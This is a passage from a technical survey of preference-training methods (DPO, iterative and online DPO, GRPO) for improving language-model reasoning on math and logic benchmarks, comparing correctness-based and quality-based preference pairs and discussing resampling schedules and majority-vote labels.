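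Their results in mathematics vary more. Gemma-2B's score rose from 45.8% to 50.6% on GSM8K and from 14.1% to 16.0% on MATH. DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct, which started much stronger, gained 0.1 points on GSM8K and 1.2 on MATH. The DPO scores are averages of three runs. Plain DPO also helped Pang and colleagues' model on GSM8K but not on MATH. A plausible explanation is that whole-solution labels carry enough information to correct common, simple errors but too little for long solutions that can fail in many places.

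Jiao and colleagues then added pairs in which both solutions were correct. They used a second model to score the steps and labeled the solution with the higher combined score as chosen. This raised LogiQA-v2 accuracy by another 2.4 points, to 55.5%, and Gemma-2B's GSM8K accuracy by 2.2 points. MATH scores changed little, falling by 0.3 points for Gemma-2B and rising by 0.5 for DeepSeekMath. A pair can therefore be useful even when both solutions reach the same final answer. On multiple-choice questions, such pairs may help by ranking lucky guesses lower.

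Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots*, used only pairs of this kind. They merged several correct solutions into a short one built on the steps they shared, then trained a model to prefer it to the originals. Accuracy improved on logic, medical and mathematical questions. But a separately fine-tuned copy of the model wrote the short solutions, so the chosen and rejected texts differed in authorship and length as well as reasoning.

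### All four combinations of correct and incorrect

If a difference in correctness drives learning, training a model to prefer incorrect solutions to correct ones should make it worse. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decomposing the Delta* with Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model that averaged about 71.1% on a group of math tests. Using the same 3,500 problems each time, they trained it to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones, one correct solution to another, one incorrect solution to another, or incorrect solutions to correct ones.

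All four versions improved, including the one with reversed pairs. Preferring correct to incorrect solutions gave the highest score, 73.0%, and preferring one incorrect solution to another gave the lowest, 71.9%. Lee and colleagues conclude that correctness contributes to learning but doesn't dominate it, and that much of the useful information lies in the quality of the reasoning.

Their result counts against a simple correctness account, but it doesn't fit a quality account well either. Incorrect solutions presumably contain worse reasoning on average, so training a model to prefer them should lower accuracy under both accounts. Swapping the chosen and rejected solutions exactly reverses the first DPO update, so if one order raises accuracy, the other should lower it, at least at first. If two correct solutions are paired in random order, the average first update is zero.

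Training the model to prefer correct solutions raised its score by 1.9 points, and training it on the reversed pairs raised it by 0.8 to 1.9 points. These gains combine the effect of the preference's direction with the effect of whatever the two versions had in common. If the two effects simply add, a rough calculation puts the contribution of direction at no more than 0.55 points and the shared effect at no less than 1.35.

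Lee and colleagues didn't identify a shared effect, but several are possible. They kept the best-performing checkpoint from each run, which tends to raise every score, and they mention no repeat runs that would show how much scores vary by chance. They also tested the models by sampling at temperature 0.7. DPO can concentrate probability on tokens that were already likely, and this would help a model that is usually right, regardless of which solution is preferred in training. Greedy decoding would remove most of that benefit.

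The finding may not carry over to a model trained on its own solutions, because in this experiment Nemotron-4B wrote all the solutions and Nemotron-8B learned from them. The smaller model was about as good at mathematics, scoring 93.3% on MATH compared with 91.2% for the larger one, so even its incorrect solutions may have contained useful material. The learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-8}$, half the lowest value that Hwang and colleagues tried, may also have been too low to reveal large differences.

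### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) introduced the idea that relative quality matters more than correctness in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. Let $\mu(x, y)$ be the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, by whatever measure one wants to improve. They propose that preference training on some natural pairs with $\mu(x, y_w) > \mu(x, y_l)$ makes the model better than the chosen response $y_w$, even though $y_w$ is no better than what the model can already produce and SFT on it therefore doesn't help.

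Two controlled experiments support this. The first measured quality by the number of bold section headings in a reply. Llama 3.2 3B normally averaged 5.9 headings, and the training replies had two or three. In the second, the chosen responses came from Llama 3.1 8B, the model being trained, and the rejected ones came from the weaker 3B model. Before training, the 8B model averaged 63.9% over eight tests.

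| Training | Headings per reply | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 | 63.9 |
| SFT on the better response | 4.4 | 62.7 |
| DPO, better over worse | 81.1 | 64.3 |
| DPO, worse over better | 1.1 | 63.2 |
| DPO, equal quality | 6.1 | not run |

The model learned to favor more headings over fewer, and it formatted its responses far more heavily than the examples, bolding nearly every word. The equal and reversed controls produced no gain, so the difference between the responses clearly mattered here. General ability improved much less, by 0.4 points.

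Geng and colleagues also used the idea on a larger scale. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model, to prefer a small model's responses to those of an even smaller one, without checking whether any answers were correct. The clearest mathematical result comes from Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters, which scored 66.2% and 39.2% on GSM8K. Tülu already scored much higher, at 76.0%, but training it to prefer the larger Qwen model's responses raised its score to 79.8%. When it was trained to prefer the 3B Qwen model's responses to the 1.5B model's, its average over 11 tests rose from 57.2% to 63.4%. This was slightly above the 63.0% reached with the original preference data, which relied on much larger models and GPT-4o as a judge.

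*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the same approach in a more recent reasoning model. SFT on solutions from Qwen3-32B lowered every score, but using DPO to train the model to prefer those solutions to ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model brought strong gains in mathematics and code.

### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple yes-or-no classifier. Each model is a vector, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that vector and the ideal one. When the student is trained to prefer one teacher's answers to another's, its vector moves, on average, in the direction of the first teacher's vector minus the second's, with both scaled to length one.

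For example, let the ideal vector be (1, 0, 0, 0), with the other coordinates representing different kinds of error. The student is (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), which gives an accuracy of 79.5%. The better teacher is (0.5, 0, 0.87, 0) and the worse one is (0.2, 0, 0, 0.98), with accuracies of 67% and 56%. Subtracting the worse teacher from the better one gives about (0.3, 0, 0.87, −0.98), whose positive first coordinate is in the direction of the ideal. Adding a tenth of this difference to the student raises its accuracy to 79.7%. Adding half of it lowers accuracy to about 76%, because the teachers' errors outweigh the useful part.

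The example works because the student's error is unrelated to the teachers' errors. If the difference between the teachers also reinforced the student's error, the student could get worse. The proof shows this is unlikely when the vectors have many dimensions. A language model is far more complicated than this classifier, but the example shows how a student can learn from teachers weaker than itself and why training for too long can undo the gain.

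Some of what looks like learning from relative quality may be learning from correctness with noisy labels. In the proof, the better teacher is the one whose answers are correct more often, although some individual pairs are in the wrong order. The same is true of the Qwen models. If their successes on GSM8K were independent, then on 40% of problems only the larger model would be correct, and on 13% only the smaller one would be. The preferred solution would then be the correct one in about three quarters of the pairs that differ in correctness.

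### Gaps that don't help

Preference training can make a model worse even when the chosen responses are better than the rejected ones. When Geng and colleagues trained Tülu to prefer responses from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one, Tülu's performance fell below its starting level. Both the chosen and rejected responses became less likely, and since both were much better than Tülu's own, they suspect that training was suppressing good behavior.

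The effect of the gap's size also depends on the test. Lee and colleagues took all rejected solutions from a 3-billion-parameter model and used increasingly capable models for the chosen ones. Scores on mathematics, the subject of the training data, barely changed, but scores on science and code improved steadily. They also had a judge model rate each solution's reasoning. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest quality gaps worked about as well as training on all 16,500, and gaps in how well each step followed from the last were the most consistently useful for selecting pairs. But they didn't control for correctness when selecting these pairs, and solutions with coherent steps are probably correct more often.

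A more basic problem is that two different models also differ in style. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show how easily style can stand in for quality. Suppose a stylistic feature, such as a bulleted list, appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen responses and $p_r$ of the rejected ones. Someone who looks only at that feature can identify the chosen response with accuracy

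$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses lists in 90% of responses and the smaller one in 30%, guessing from lists alone would identify the chosen response 80% of the time. More data from the same two models won't reduce this pattern. DPO can widen the margin by teaching the model to write lists.

Curci and colleagues trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on responses from several fixed pairs of models, and its average score on four tests fell by 0.14 points. Training on the original data, in which many models wrote the responses and a judge ranked them, raised the average by 4.80 points. On GSM8K, the score rose by 0.50 points with the fixed pairs and 6.29 with the original data. Using more models to write the responses, without a judge, recovered part of the difference for most of the models they tested.

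DPO can also fail for reasons other than the pairs. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports that DPO on the *Olmo 3* pairs at first made its model less accurate than it had been after SFT. The model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, and a mechanism for balancing their workload had changed the top choice for 54% of tokens. DPO preserved the model's reasoning when that mechanism was switched off.

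Sampling both solutions from one model removes the difference between authors, but style can still vary with correctness and give the model a shortcut. In one set of logic puzzles, *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* found that incorrect solutions ran much longer. Length alone separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUC of 0.71, which means that in a random pair of one correct and one incorrect solution, the correct one would be shorter about 71% of the time. A model trained on such pairs could learn to write shorter solutions without learning to avoid the errors.

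### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The evidence supports some role for both correctness and the quality of reasoning. The equal and reversed controls in Geng and colleagues' work show that the direction of the difference matters, and the first-error pairs show that its location matters too. Correctness may be useful largely because it is an easily obtained sign of better reasoning. Existing experiments can't establish this for a model trained on its own solutions, because almost all of them change the author, the style or the amount of information along with the label.

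A better test would use one model, sample many solutions to each problem and build several sets of pairs from the same problems. A judge would rate the reasoning without seeing the final answer, and the chosen and rejected solutions would have similar lengths. The explanations then predict different changes in accuracy:

| Chosen over rejected | If correctness matters | If reasoning quality matters | If training has a shared side effect |
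|---|---|---|---|
| Correct over incorrect, similar reasoning | gain | no change | gain |
| Better over worse reasoning, both correct | no change | gain | gain |
| Incorrect but mostly sound over correct but flawed | loss | gain | gain |
| Two correct solutions in random order | no change | no change | gain |

The third row is the most informative, because the correct solution in each pair is the lower-quality one. The random pairs would reveal any effect common to all the sets, like the one Lee and colleagues' results suggest. Each set would need several training runs, with checkpoints selected on separate problems and accuracy measured under both greedy decoding and sampling.

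The main difficulty is finding enough solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. On problems with numerical answers, the earlier rough estimate was that 1.5% of correct solutions are flawed. If the model solves each problem half the time, 100 samples per problem would yield an average of about 0.75 flawed but correct solutions, so a few thousand problems should be enough. Multiple-choice questions would supply them faster, but many would be lucky guesses with little reasoning to compare.

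## Repeated rounds, fresh samples and the size of the gains

In a fixed set of preference pairs, the rejected solutions contain mistakes the model made before training. After a few thousand updates, it may be making different ones. Most researchers therefore train in rounds, in which the trained model attempts the problems again and its new solutions are used to make new pairs.

### Choices within a round

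The latest model usually writes the new solutions, but *LegalDrill* (2026) says in its general description that a stronger teacher model can supply them. A teacher makes it possible to form pairs for problems the student never solves, but the chosen and rejected solutions may then differ in which model wrote them as well as in correctness.

Each round can continue from the latest model or, as in STaR, restart from the original one. Restarting keeps one bad round from damaging all the later ones, but the model has to learn everything from the current set of pairs.

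Researchers also have to decide whether to keep pairs from earlier rounds. V-STaR pooled the solutions from every round to train its verifier, whereas *LegalDrill* describes using only the current round's pairs. Old pairs add data and cover problems that the model no longer gets wrong. But the current model might never write the solutions they contain, so training on them may do little to change what it does write.

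The choice of reference model affects how far the model can move. Suppose each round reaches the exact optimum of the objective behind DPO, with reward $r$ and penalty strength $\beta$. If the reference is always the original model, $\pi_0$, every round has the same target, and new samples only help the model get closer to it. If each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, the changes compound. After $T$ rounds, the optimum is

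$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x) \, e^{T r(x, y)/\beta}$$

With β = 1 and a reward of 1 for correct solutions, one round trained to its optimum multiplies the odds of a correct solution by about 2.7. Four rounds multiply them by about 55 and have the same optimum as a single round with a quarter of the β. Real training stops well short of the optimum, but updating the reference model each round still removes the pull back toward the original model.

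### Why later rounds add less

As a model learns to solve a fixed set of problems, it produces fewer pairs of correct and incorrect chains to train on. The table follows 1,000 hypothetical problems through two rounds, with eight samples per problem. The problems start in three groups, with solve rates of 50%, 90% and 1%. Each round is assumed to raise the first two groups' rates sharply and to double the third's.

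| Stage | 400 medium problems | 300 easy problems | 300 hard problems | Average accuracy | Problems that yield a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 90% | 1% | 47% | 591 |
| After one round | 90% | 99% | 2% | 66% | 296 |
| After two rounds | 99% | 99.9% | 4% | 71% | 117 |

The first round adds 19 points and the second adds 5. By then the model almost always solves the easy and medium problems, so it produces few incorrect solutions to them, and it still produces few correct solutions to the hard ones. Pang and colleagues' gains on GSM8K also shrank, from 17.5 points in the first round to half a point in the fourth.

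Training also makes the model's samples less varied, because it concentrates probability on solutions the model already favors. The samples' answers agree more often, and eight samples cover fewer approaches than they did at the start.

One response is to draw more samples. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, tested this over four rounds with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using about 40,000 problems per round. With two samples per problem, they collected about 5,200 pairs and raised average accuracy on five math tests from 17.9% to 21.7%. With 16 samples, they collected about 16,200 pairs but reached only 20.7%. The 16-sample run had scored 21.5% after its first round, so the next three rounds didn't improve accuracy and may have reduced it. When they limited every run to 5,000 pairs, accuracy was 21.3% or 21.4% however many samples they drew.

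Rao and colleagues blame solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. When a model needs many attempts to get a problem right, its one solution with the right answer is more likely to be a lucky guess. This is plausible, but the differences are small, and the standard deviations for the trained Llama models are 0.3 to 0.8 points. Their setup also seems to suit this model badly. The model scored 29.0% on 500 MATH problems before training, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues measured 47.4% for the same model on a test of the same name. Part of the gain may therefore come from better formatting.

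Their own method uses two samples and repairs failures. If both solutions are wrong, the method gives the model one of them together with the correct answer, and the model writes a corrected version. The method then removes the final answer from the correction and keeps the correction only if the model can reach the right answer from the remaining steps. The corrected solution becomes the chosen one, paired with the original failure. Accuracy rose with each round, from 19.8% after the first to 22.2% after the fourth. The final accuracy is only half a point above that of ordinary DPO with two samples.

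Small gains on hard problems in one round can also provide the training data for larger gains in the next, as long as the model doesn't lose too much variety first. In the made-up example, the number of hard problems that yield a pair grows from 23 to 45 and then to 84 as their solve rate rises from 1% to 4%.

### From rounds to continuous resampling

Lanchantin and colleagues compared different values of $s$, the number of training steps before the model that generates the samples is replaced with the latest version. Offline training never replaces it, online training replaces it at every step, and semi-online training falls in between.

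They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NuminaMath with 64 problems per step. An interval of 100 steps covers 6,400 problems, and one pass through the training set contains about 40 intervals. Each interval is similar in size to one round on GSM8K, but it uses new problems as well as new solutions, which avoids much of the depletion described above.

Each model's accuracy is averaged over 50 solutions per problem, sampled at temperature 0.6. The table gives percentages, with standard errors in brackets.

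| Training | Steps between resamplings | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) | 23.7 (5.2) |
| Offline DPO | never | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) | 28.8 (7.0) |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) | 35.1 (5.3) |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) | 31.4 (4.3) |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) | 32.9 (5.2) |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) | 33.6 (5.1) |

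Offline DPO gained 6.3 points on Math500, and resampling added another 3.5 to 5.2 points. Resampling at every step was no better than resampling every 100 steps. The standard errors cover variation between sampled answers but apparently not between training runs, so the small differences among the last four rows mean little. The 70-billion-parameter version of the model scored 67.2% on Math500 without this training, so the best run closed a little over half the gap to a model nearly nine times its size.

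In the math experiments, the semi-online and online runs updated the reference model along with the sampling model, while the offline run kept the original reference. Fresh solutions and the updated reference could therefore both have contributed to the gain over offline training.

In the same paper's chat experiments, all of the DPO runs kept the original reference, so changes to the reference can't explain the differences between them. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge, offline DPO won 53.2% of comparisons and online DPO won 83.1%. Fresh samples clearly matter in that setting, but offline training was at a disadvantage. The run used only 1,000 prompts for 1,500 steps, so offline DPO went over the same responses nearly 50 times. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also reports higher win rates for iterative than for offline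 DPO, though iterative DPO requires repeatedly generating and labelling responses.

The main reason to resample less often is the time and energy needed to generate solutions. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), generation took more of both than updating the model during the RLVR stage of Olmo 3. With an interval of 100 steps, many machines can generate solutions in parallel without waiting for each update. The longer interval is therefore better if accuracy is the same.

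### Why online DPO resembles GRPO

DPO and GRPO have very different formulas, so their similar scores may seem surprising. The mathematics of the previous section explains much of it. For a problem with solve rate $p$, the average first DPO update on a pair has the direction $\nabla p / (p(1-p))$, where $\nabla p$ is the direction that raises the solve rate fastest. If both the sampling model and the reference are replaced at every step, every update is a first update. All margins are zero, every pair has a weight of 0.5β, and the average update from $N$ samples is

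$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 - p^N - (1-p)^N}{p(1-p)} \, \nabla p$$

The numerator in the DPO formula is the chance that the problem yields a pair. Lanchantin and colleagues' version of GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each solution's score, which makes its average update proportional to $\nabla p$ alone. Both methods therefore push a problem's solve rate in the same direction but weight problems differently. With eight samples, the fraction in the DPO formula is about 4 at a solve rate of 50%, 6.3 at 10% or 90%, and 7.8 at 1%. Compared with GRPO, DPO thus gives very easy and very hard problems up to twice as much weight relative to problems with a 50% solve rate.

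This account covers only the average update, leaving out noise and GRPO's small penalty for moving away from the original model. Under this account, β seems to lose its usual role in fully online DPO and only scale the size of each step.

Several of Lanchantin and colleagues' other results are consistent with this. They tried a version of DPO that pairs every correct solution with every incorrect one and averages the losses, and they also tried adding the GRPO loss to it. Neither differed noticeably from DPO on one random pair. For GRPO, increasing the group from four solutions to eight raised Math500 accuracy from 55.7% to 58.1%, but 12 solutions gave only 57.6%.

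### Keeping online training stable

Updating the reference model also mattered for stability. When Lanchantin and colleagues ran online DPO on math problems without updating the reference model, solutions became extremely short and accuracy on the validation problems dropped. Early in training, the model's short solutions were correct more often than its long ones, so the preference pairs favored short solutions. The distribution of solution lengths had two peaks, one very short and one very long, which the researchers suspect made the collapse more likely. In stable runs, solutions gradually became longer.

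The model's outputs lost variety even in the stable runs. The usual measure of variety is entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it is nearly certain of one. Entropy fell substantially in every semi-online and online math run, under both DPO and GRPO. The offline run showed no such fall, but its entropy was measured on solutions the model had written before training, so the measurements couldn't have revealed one. Adding a reward for entropy, at four strengths, didn't reliably keep it steady.

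Some runs diverged suddenly. Lanchantin and colleagues reduced this by changing ε, a small constant in Adam, the optimizer that turns gradients into updates. Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus ε. If ε is tiny, the updates stay almost the same size even when the gradient is close to zero and mostly noise. The team set ε to $10^{-4}$ for mathematics and $10^{-8}$ for chat. The larger value slows learning, which a higher learning rate can offset.

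Later training can also erase the gains. After online DPO on math, the model scored 58.7% on Math500, but further training on chat prompts alone lowered this to 33.3%, well below its score before either round of training. Training on math and chat prompts together preserved most of the improvement, with a score of 57.3%.

### Other comparisons with reinforcement learning

In Tu and colleagues' comparison of pairing rules, one round of DPO raised Qwen2.5-7B from 64.2% to 74.2% on 500 MATH problems but barely helped Llama 3.1 8B. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B did gain 6.3 points in Lanchantin and colleagues' offline run. Their training set was much larger and more varied than the MATH problems Tu and colleagues used, which may explain part of the difference.

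Tu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rounds of DPO on a single 80 GB GPU, reaching an average of 48.2% on five math tests. They compared it with three published models. Two trained with reinforcement learning scored 48.8% and 47.7%. The third, an iterative DPO model that Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) built from the same starting model, scored 47.0%.

Zhang and colleagues' project offers a second comparison, because they also trained the same model with PPO. They scored solutions with fixed rules instead of a learned reward model and paired the highest-scoring solution with the lowest-scoring one. RLHFlow's *Online-DPO-R1* lists the results, in percent:

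| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 52.4 | 30.2 |
| Repeated SFT on correct solutions only | 20.0 | 77.6 | 44.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.7 | 76.8 | 47.0 |
| PPO | 43.3 | 79.4 | 51.8 |
| Initial SFT alone | 20.0 | 73.2 | 44.4 |
| Initial SFT, then iterative DPO | 30.0 | 84.4 | 51.8 |

PPO scores an average of 4.8 points higher than iterative DPO across five tests when neither has initial SFT. Most of that lead comes from the AIME, where PPO solved 13 of the 30 problems and DPO solved 8. On the other four tests, PPO's average lead is only 1.9 points. DPO catches up when it starts from a model with initial SFT, but in that comparison DPO has extra training data.

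The averages also overstate DPO's advantage over SFT on correct solutions. DPO scored 2.6 points higher overall, but half of that comes from solving two more AIME problems, and SFT did slightly better on MATH 500. Training on correct solutions alone produced most of the improvement over the untrained model.

Two 2026 results differ on whether DPO or GRPO works better. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B to write long reasoning chains, and its best average was 40.6% with DPO and 34.8% with GRPO. However, the model is very small, and they did most of their tuning on DPO. *Aletheia* (2026) trained models to judge whether code is correct. With Olmo 3 7B, GRPO did best on every test set and both measures, and SFT on successful outputs narrowly beat DPO. The DPO runs appear to have used outputs sampled in advance, so some of GRPO's advantage may come from fresh samples.

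For models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, iterative or online DPO comes close to matching the results of reinforcement learning on mathematics. These experiments don't show whether this holds for much larger models, harder problems or much longer training runs.

### Reliable answers and newly solvable problems

A model's score can rise because it now reliably solves problems it used to solve only sometimes, or because it can solve problems it couldn't solve before. The made-up cases below show how each kind of gain affects the chance that at least one of four solutions is correct (pass@4) and the chance that all four are.

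| Solve rate before and after | At least one of four correct | All four correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 95% | 99.8% to over 99.9% | 41% to 81% |
| 10% to 30% | 34% to 76% | 0.01% to 0.8% |
| 0.1% to 10% | 0.4% to 34% | nearly 0 to 0.01% |

The model becomes much more reliable on the 80% problem, but pass@4 barely changes. On the 10% problem, pass@4 more than doubles, although the original model could already have solved it with a few more attempts. A rise in pass@4 is therefore weak evidence of new ability. Only the last case comes close to being a newly solvable problem, and telling it apart from the second case requires hundreds of samples from the original model.

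Preference training should improve reliability more easily because it requires a smaller change in the model. Raising a problem's solve rate from $q$ to $\eta$ requires a KL divergence from the original model of at least

$$\eta \log \frac{\eta}{q} + (1 - \eta) \log \frac{1 - \eta}{1 - q}$$

Raising a model's solve rate from 50% to 90% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.37 nats from the starting model. The minimum rises to 2.2 nats if the starting rate is one in 16, and to 5.9 if it is one in 1,000. Rao and colleagues prove an approximate version of this bound, in which the required divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts needed to find a correct solution. They also measured the divergence after training and found that it was more than twice as large with 16 samples per problem as with two.

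Tu and colleagues' results fit the reliability account. DPO raised their models' accuracy but barely changed pass@8. The trained models answered correctly more often, but mostly on problems that the original models could already solve within eight attempts.

*Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger count of problems solved. Its models answer questions by writing logical constraints for Z3, a program that checks whether a set of constraints can all hold at once, and can revise them after seeing Z3's output. SFT trained the models on traces that had the right answer and made meaningful use of Z3. DPO then trained them to prefer such traces to failed or poorly supported ones. The tests covered 7,254 problems from 37 datasets, with four attempts at each problem. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's results in percent.

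| Training | Average accuracy | At least one of four correct | All four correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 97.0 | 64.1 |
| SFT | 96.0 | 99.5 | 89.2 |
| SFT, then DPO | 97.0 | 99.8 | 91.7 |

The SFT and DPO models both solved 7,213 of the problems at least once in four attempts. The DPO model alone solved another 25, and the SFT model alone solved another 8. The net gain was 17 problems, while the number solved on all four attempts grew by about 180. Even some of the 17 may reflect better reliability on problems that the SFT model could have solved on a fifth attempt.

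More SFT could have produced much of this reliability. After SFT followed by DPO, the model got all four attempts right on 43.9% of 1,000 problems from five harder test sets. When Ganguly and colleagues used the same amount of computation for further SFT instead, the figure was 44.0%. DPO gave better coverage, with 71.8% of the problems solved at least once, compared with 70.0% after further SFT and 71.5% before either.

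The same paper has some evidence of new ability. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model failed all four attempts on 215 problems, and the DPO-trained model solved about 206 of them at least once. Four failures don't prove that the untrained model couldn't solve a problem, but another test gave it more attempts. On 180 problems from six datasets, the untrained model solved 91.1% within 16 attempts, while the trained model solved 94.8% within four. The difference of about seven problems is small but hard to explain by reliability alone.

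However, another model, DeepSeek-v4 Flash, wrote the training traces, so the student could have picked up methods it would never have found by itself. The share of its Z3 calls that returned errors also fell from 41.3% to 19.0%, so some of the new solutions probably reflect better tool use more than better reasoning.

A model that trains only on its own solutions could plausibly gain new ability in two ways. It might apply what it learned from one problem to another it could not solve before. Repeated rounds could also make rare successes frequent, as with the hard problems in the example above. Tu and colleagues' pass@8 results and the Sequent-Prover counts do not rule out this second way, because neither experiment drew enough samples to track very rare successes over many rounds.

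### The method in 2026

Iterative DPO on a model's own solutions is still used where computing power is limited. It raised Llama-2-70B-Chat's score on GSM8K by 26 points, but its gains on newer models tend to be smaller. With long reasoning chains switched off, Rao and colleagues' best results raised Qwen3-4B's average score from 55.2% to 57.8% and Qwen3-8B's from 54.6% to 57.6%. They attribute the small gains to the extensive reinforcement learning that these models had already received.

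Some open reasoning models still include a DPO stage between SFT and RLVR. *Olmo 3* reports percentage scores after each stage. Each AIME score averages 32 attempts per problem. OMEGA is another set of math problems.

| Model and stage | MATH | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OMEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, SFT | 94.4 | 69.6 | 57.6 | 37.8 |
| 7B, then DPO | 92.4 | 74.6 | 62.7 | 40.5 |
| 7B, then RLVR | 95.1 | 71.6 | 64.6 | 45.0 |
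| 32B, SFT | 95.6 | 73.5 | 66.2 | 43.1 |
| 32B, then DPO | 95.9 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 45.2 |
| 32B, then RLVR | 96.1 | 76.8 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| 32B, longer RLVR | 96.2 | 80.6 | 78.1 | 53.4 |

DPO added about 5 points on both AIME tests for the smaller model and 2.5 to 4.5 for the larger one. The Olmo team found that RLVR improved the model more after DPO than directly after SFT. The first RLVR run for the 32-billion-parameter model lasted 750 steps. Extending it to 2,300 steps raised the AIME 2025 score by another 5.6 points, and the model was still improving when the team stopped for lack of computing power.

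The Olmo 3 team describes DPO as expanding the model's "reasoning frontier" beyond what SFT alone can provide. Average accuracy can't confirm this, because it would also rise if the model became more reliable on problems it could already solve. The gains also aren't evidence for training on a model's own solutions, because other models wrote both solutions in each pair. Olmo 3 samples its own solutions in the RLVR stage.

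## Pairs labelled by agreement when no answer key exists

Without an answer key or a checker, the model's own samples can supply the labels. The argument for trusting them has three steps:

1. Correct solutions to a problem all reach the same answer, while incorrect solutions go wrong in different ways and scatter over many answers.
2. The most frequent answer among the samples is therefore probably correct.
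3. Training the model to prefer solutions that reach this answer therefore improves it.

### When samples share a misconception

Voting can find the correct answer even when a model usually gets a problem wrong, as long as its errors are spread across many different answers. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time and reaches no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time. With enough samples, the correct answer will almost always be the most frequent.

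But all the samples come from one model, which may repeatedly misread a problem in the same way. If it subtracted five rolls from every tray in 60% of its attempts at the bakery problem, most solutions would give 15, and voting would label the correct answer, 25, as wrong.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate this kind of error from bad luck in sampling. They analyze a problem with only two possible answers, a solve rate of $p$ and $m$ samples. The chance that the vote differs from the answer the model favors in the long run is at most

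$$e^{-2m(p - 1/2)^2}$$

More samples therefore remove the bad luck. If the model favors the wrong answer, they only make the wrong label more certain, as the chance of a correct label shows:

| Solve rate | 9 samples | 33 samples | 101 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 40% | 27% | 12% | 2% |

A misconception can produce as large a majority as a sound method, so the votes alone can't distinguish the two. *Dual Consensus* (2026) uses a two-stage vote to avoid false majorities in RLVR, but its model scored only 0.9 points higher on 500 MATH problems than one trained with plain voting.

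Votes are still a good guide on many problems. In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared vote counts with correctness using Somers' D, a rank correlation that is 1 if more votes always go with correctness and 0 if the two are unrelated. On GSM8K, the correlation rose from 0.39 with two samples per problem to 0.80 with eight and 0.89 with 16. On MATH, it was 0.68 with eight samples.

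### What training on the vote does

The first DPO update on pairs labelled with an answer key raises the model's solve rate on average. By the same reasoning, the first update on pairs labelled by agreement raises the probability of the majority-vote answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Training therefore makes the model's single attempts more like its majority vote, which helps most when the vote is much more accurate than a single attempt.

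Wang and colleagues tested this with online DPO on five models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on a test's questions, without the answers, and then measured its average accuracy on the same questions. Accuracy rose in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and test and fell slightly in one. Training collapsed in the other two. After training on 500 MATH problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved about 90% of those its votes had solved before training, plus some they hadn't. These gains don't show how well the models would do on new questions.

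Both collapses happened on the 2025 AIME, where the two models started at 0.8% and 0.3% accuracy. Nearly all the labels for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct were wrong. As training went on, the share of its samples that agreed approached 100%, while its accuracy fell to zero.

### Agreement between a weak and a strong model

In weak-to-strong training, two models can check each other. Yang and colleagues used Llama2-70b as the strong model and Llama2-7b, Gemma-2b or Mistral-7b as the weak one. The strong model received 7,000 GSM8K questions or 6,000 MATH questions without answers.

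Training began with SFT. The weak model wrote one solution to each question, and the strong model wrote another after seeing four of the weak model's solutions as examples. The researchers kept the questions on which the two final answers matched and fine-tuned the strong model on both solutions. On GSM8K, they ran a second round that compared the answers of two fine-tuned versions of the strong model.

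Matching answers in the first round were correct 88% to 92% of the time on GSM8K. The reasoning was less reliable, and GPT-4o judged only 73% to 80% of the solutions it checked to be free of errors. On MATH, when Llama2-7b and the strong model agreed on an answer, it was correct only 46% of the time. The other two weak models matched the strong model on so few answers (448 and 584) that the researchers added random questions on which the models disagreed. Only 25% to 32% of the answers in these enlarged sets were correct. The matching answers alone were probably correct about 60% of the time, judging by how many questions each weak model solved.

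For preference optimization, the researchers next had the fine-tuned strong model solve each question ten times, and they dropped questions on which fewer than six solutions agreed. They treated the most frequent answer as correct and put the weak model's solution in every pair. If the weak model's solution had that answer, it was chosen, and a strong-model solution with a different answer was rejected. Otherwise, it was rejected, and a strong-model solution with the most frequent answer was chosen. In the roommate problem, the weak model's answer of 15 was rejected and the strong model's 25 was chosen.

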